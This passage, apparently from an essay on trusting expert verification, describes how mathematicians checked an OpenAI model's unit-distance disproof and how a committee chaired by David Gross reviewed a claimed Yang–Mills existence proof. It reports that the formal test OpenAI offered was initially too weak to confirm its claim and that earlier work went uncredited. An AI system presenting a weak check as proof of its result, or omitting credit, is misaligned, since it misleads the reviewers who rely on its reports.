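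OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the number theory involved, to check the argument, and he was soon convinced. Litt and eight others then published a shorter, somewhat more general version with their comments. Their acknowledgements list no funding from OpenAI. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, writes that he doesn't have the background to assess the disproof in detail. He had seen the reactions of people who did understand it, and he would still have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Gowers, though an author of the paper that confirms the result, depends on other people's expertise in the way Hardwig defended.

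The rewritten proof takes only a few pages to explain to a reader with some graduate training in number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks its length made it easier to verify, because people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

The mathematicians also explained why others had missed the construction. Erdős's grid corresponds to one number system, the complex numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and gets more pairs by taking larger numbers. The AI model instead kept the numbers bounded in size and used more and more complicated number systems. Will Sawin showed that the obvious generalization, taking larger numbers in any one fixed system, only recovers Erdős's result, so mathematicians had no reason to expect that changing the system would help. He also identified serious obstacles to extending the method to two related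 problems, including the three-dimensional version.

Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything. He concluded that it showed number theory is more useful in this area than they had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

Others could build on the result immediately. In the nine authors' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Senger (2026) reported in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had already raised the exponent to 1.014114. Senger released his unfinished work on the upper bound because of the renewed interest in the problem.

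### The Yang–Mills committee

The proof about Yang–Mills theory was much harder for outsiders to judge. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced such a proof in October 2026 and gave it to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem about the theory. OpenAI's result answers half of that problem, but the other half, the mass gap, remained open.

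The committee concentrated on what Lean could not settle. In their November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and the formal problem matched the standard ones. They kept the material private during this check. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to publish it and mentions 1,147 pages that would have to wait even after the Lean version came out.

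By November 25, the committee had accepted the result, but it had found two faults. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The members wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

Someone who can't follow either the physics or the Lean code has decent grounds for accepting this verdict, because the members are leading experts who put their names to it. OpenAI approached them, which is a reason for caution, but they published criticisms that OpenAI had no interest in seeing published. Their acceptance applies more to the truth of the theorem than to the reasons for it, and they plan meetings to help physicists and mathematicians understand the work.

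Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay for checking is valuable, but they decided that a committee like theirs shouldn't set the policy alone, so on November 25 they released all the remaining OpenAI material they held. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. Jaffe and Frank Quinn had argued in 1993 that mathematicians should clearly label speculative results.
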